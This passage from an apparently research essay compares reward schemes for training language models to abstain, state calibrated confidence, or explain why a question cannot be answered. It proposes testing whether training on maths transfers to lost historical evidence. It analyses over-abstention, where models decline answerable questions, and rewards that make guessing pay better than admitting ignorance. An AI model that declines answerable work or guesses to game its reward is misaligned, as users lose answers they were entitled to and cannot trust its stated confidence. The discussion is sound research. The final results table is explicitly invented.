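| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

The strong SelfAware results may not reflect transfer from maths to factual questions, because Shi and colleagues used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable tests were in maths. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would score 100%. Including SelfAware's answerable questions could have ruled this out.

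This reward can favour "I don't know" on questions that are merely hard. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a problem is one of the 10% that are unanswerable. Declining scores 0.1 on average, while answering scores 0.9 × p, where p is the model's chance of being right if the problem has an answer. Declining therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. If half the problems are unanswerable, declining scores higher unless the model is certain. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training and 45% when they made up half.

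Ordinary training doesn't always make models less likely to abstain. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models only on solvable puzzles and maths problems. Llama3-8B's detection of unsolvable problems fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 38.8% to 62.6%. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer would have to measure it each time.

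Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a reply that the model never gives. The models in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) never declined a problem before training, so there were no refusals to reward. To fix this, the paper turned failed attempts into examples of refusal, each with a short summary of what the model had tried. A refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

### Rewarding honest confidence

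Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence with each answer and rewarded it for both. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% confidence scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 90%, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27. In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its real confidence in it.

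Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each need two paragraphs to answer. For each question, the model received eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two it needed. After this training, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets the gap was wider, at 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training.

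On unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities for incompatible answers could also add up to more than 100%, as if it gave the low count for Italy 70% and the high count 60%.

Of these methods, removing paragraphs probably comes closest to imitating a damaged historical record. The question stays the same while the evidence changes, so the model can't tell from the wording whether the question can be answered. But the reward requires a known answer, and a user who sees a stated confidence of 30% can't tell whether the model has forgotten something or nobody has the evidence. Later variants still train models to express a degree of confidence, not to explain why they can't answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases the reward on entropy instead of only on whether the answer was right.

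### Rewarding the right explanation

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward a model for explaining why it cannot answer. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. The researchers first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with this reward on maths problems, roughly 30% of which were unanswerable. They report that it became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at handling unanswerable questions.

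A reward like this would work well for questions about the population of Roman Italy. A reply would get only 0.3 if it wrongly said the question can't be answered because the census totals are lost, and 1 if it correctly said the problem is that we don't know whom the officials counted.

The reward encourages the model to admit that a question is flawed, but it is less suitable for answerable questions, where it discourages the model from admitting its own ignorance. A wrong answer to an answerable question earns 0, while "I don't know" earns −1. Liang and colleagues chose these values to stop the model from declining too often, but as a result, a model that recognises a question as sound and doesn't know the answer does better by guessing.

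### Training on both kinds of uncertainty

Ren and colleagues, who built UA-Bench, trained models to distinguish problems that lack necessary information from problems that are too hard for them. They started from maths problems with integer answers and had GPT-5 mini rewrite some of them, either removing a necessary condition or making the problem so hard that a model would be unlikely to solve it without a calculator or code. Another model checked that each hard version still had a unique answer and each incomplete version didn't. If a rewrite failed the check, they tried again, up to five attempts in all.

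The training set had 5,000 problems: 2,852 originals, 1,594 that were too hard and 554 that lacked a condition. The model could give an answer, say that the problem was beyond its ability, or say that the problem itself was at fault. The stated reward rule works out as follows:

| Reply | Original problem | Made too hard | Missing a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | No answer on file | No right answer exists |
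| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Beyond my ability" | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "The problem is at fault" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When a model answers an original problem, it earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is its chance of being right. Answering therefore earns more than admitting inability if p is above 50%.

The threshold for answering rises if the problem might be one of those made too hard. If the chance of that is 20%, admitting inability scores 0.2 on average. Answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so it is the better choice only if p, the chance that the answer will be marked right, is above 60%.

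The reward also makes blaming the problem risky. Suppose the model thinks there is a 60% chance that a condition is missing, a 30% chance that the problem is too hard and a 10% chance that it is an original. Blaming the problem has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while admitting inability has an expected reward of 0.3. The model should therefore admit inability even though a missing condition is more likely. The same caution would help with history questions.

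Ren and colleagues trained two models this way, each for about 16 hours on eight graphics processors. For the smaller one, Qwen3-4B, they also trained a copy on answerable problems alone. The last two columns give F1 scores, not shares of questions:

| Model and training | Tasks | Accuracy | Recognising flawed questions | Recognising its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | Maths | 72.3% | 68.6% | 23.3% |
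| Answerable problems only | Maths | 72.7% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| All three kinds | Maths | 73.4% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | Factual | 6.1% | 67.6% | 7.6% |
| Answerable problems only | Factual | 7.0% | 69.6% | 1.7% |
| All three kinds | Factual | 7.0% | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, before | Maths | 77.7% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| All three kinds | Maths | 77.9% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, before | Factual | 5.3% | 60.8% | 35.6% |
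| All three kinds | Factual | 5.8% | 71.2% | 54.1% |

Training on answerable problems alone made Qwen3-4B much worse at recognising flawed maths questions. It did not make the model worse at recognising flawed factual questions, but there the model almost stopped recognising its own limits.

Training on all three kinds mainly taught Qwen3-4B to admit its own limits. Its score for recognising flawed questions hardly changed and stayed close to the 66.7% that a model would get by calling every question flawed. But such a model would score zero for recognising its own limits, averaging 33.3% across the two measures. Qwen3-4B's average in maths rose from 45.9% to 61.0%, so it learned to separate the two cases better.

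### Declining too much and blaming the question

Any reward for abstaining risks making the model abstain too often. Peng and colleagues compared their method with TruthRL, an earlier method that rewards a refusal more than a wrong answer. Qwen3-1.7B trained with TruthRL declined 18.6% of questions and answered 39.0% correctly. The same model trained with their method declined 10.6% and answered 45.5% correctly.

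Their method rewards the model for declining a problem as "beyond my capabilities" according to how often it fails that problem. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the reward for declining is proportional to a target accuracy minus the share of correct attempts. With a target of 80%, declining earns points on a problem the model solves 10% of the time and loses points on one it solves 90% of the time. The target rises during training.

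A separate rule discourages the model from calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The model earns 1 point for a correct "unsolvable", loses 0.5 for a false one, and gets 0 for any other wrong answer. A model with no idea of the answer should then say "unsolvable" only if it thinks the chance that the problem is unsolvable is above a third. Without the penalty, saying "unsolvable" would raise its expected score even if it thought that chance was tiny.

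However, the penalty lowered detection when the training set contained no unsolvable problems. Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate was 68.8% without the penalty and 4.2% with it, because "unsolvable" was the wrong answer to every training problem. Developers who penalise false claims that evidence is lost therefore also need training examples in which evidence is lost.

Two of Ren and colleagues' cases show how training can change the reason a model gives. One problem is to count the ways to place 2,500 chess kings on a 100 × 100 board under certain conditions, and the answer is 2. Before training, the model said the problem was at fault, and afterwards it said the derivation was too hard for it. The other question is what people who were born deaf hear when they think. Before training, the model said it lacked access to the relevant studies, and afterwards it said the question has no single objective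 answer. Ren and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but the second is debatable. Researchers can interview deaf people about their thoughts, so the original reply at least pointed the user towards evidence.

Training on written examples can also make a model less accurate. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before rewarding it for accurate confidence in maths. Its confidence became more accurate, but it answered 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. They suspect the model had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

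### Does training in maths transfer to history?

Ren and colleagues' results are the best evidence of transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B only on maths, yet its scores on factual questions rose by 10 points for recognising flaws in the question and by 18 points for recognising its own limits. Models may already detect some problems that they don't report, as Liu and colleagues found in the activations of reasoning models. If so, training on maths could teach models to act on such signals in other subjects too.

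When evidence has been lost, though, a model may have no signal to act on. The question about the census of 97 BCE looks complete, and practice with incomplete maths problems will not teach a model which census totals survive.

The instructions used in UA-Bench could be harmful for questions about history. Ren and colleagues trained and tested the models with the same prompt, which tells a model to reason only from the information in the question. The question about 115/4 BCE doesn't contain the census total, so a model that took the prompt literally would have to call the question unanswerable.

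The factual test is also weak evidence about history. Its unanswerable questions come from SelfAware and its answerable ones from other datasets. In SelfAware, whether a question is answerable can usually be identified from vocabulary alone, so some of the improvement could come from recognising a style of question.

Training on maths problems with missing conditions seems more likely to transfer to historical questions when the user supplies the sources. Suppose a user says that the census of 28 BCE recorded 4,063,000 "heads" and asks for the number of citizens. The model must divide by the share of citizens who were counted, which the user hasn't given. This is almost exactly a maths problem with a missing condition, so the model might correctly name the missing share. It might then ask the user for it, which is the right response to an incomplete homework problem but useless here. To avoid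 that mistake, the model would also have to know that historians don't have the number either.

### A direct test

To measure transfer, researchers could train copies of one model on different material and give them all the same historical test:

- One copy gets no further training.
- One trains on answerable history questions.
- One trains on maths problems of the three kinds that Ren and colleagues used.
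- One trains on history questions that include real gaps in the record.

The third copy shows whether maths is enough. The second shows whether simply practising history explains any improvement in the fourth.

Seshat could supply the historical training data. Researchers would use only values that a specialist has confirmed as unknown, and pair each one with a recorded value for the same trait in a similar society. Questions that have a recorded answer but that the model consistently gets wrong before training would become examples of model ignorance. The coders' notes on why a value is unknown would become reference explanations.

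A reward for this data could combine the methods above:

| Reply | Answer is on record | Evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer, or a conjecture stated as fact | −1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "No evidence survives", with the right reason | −3 | +1 |
| "No evidence survives", with a wrong reason | −3 | +0.3 |

With a 3-point penalty, the threshold for claiming that evidence is lost is again 75% confidence, provided the model has the right reason. To earn +1 on a disputed number, such as the population of Italy, a reply would also have to give the range that historians defend.

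The test should cover regions and periods that were absent from the training data, and include obscure numbers that do survive. Here are two invented results for the copy trained on maths:

| Result | Says "no evidence survives" when it is lost | Says so when the answer is on record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| After training, if the skill transfers | 70% | 10% | 7 |
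| After training, if only caution transfers | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |

A test of only lost numbers would show the same improvement in both cases. With 400 questions of each kind, each percentage would be uncertain by at most about 5 points either way, so these results would be easy to tell apart.

Researchers should run the test twice, once with the model answering from memory and once with the relevant sources in the prompt. If training in maths helps only when the sources are present, the model has learned to identify what information a text lacks. It would still need to learn which records survive, or search for them, before it could answer the question about 97 BCE.
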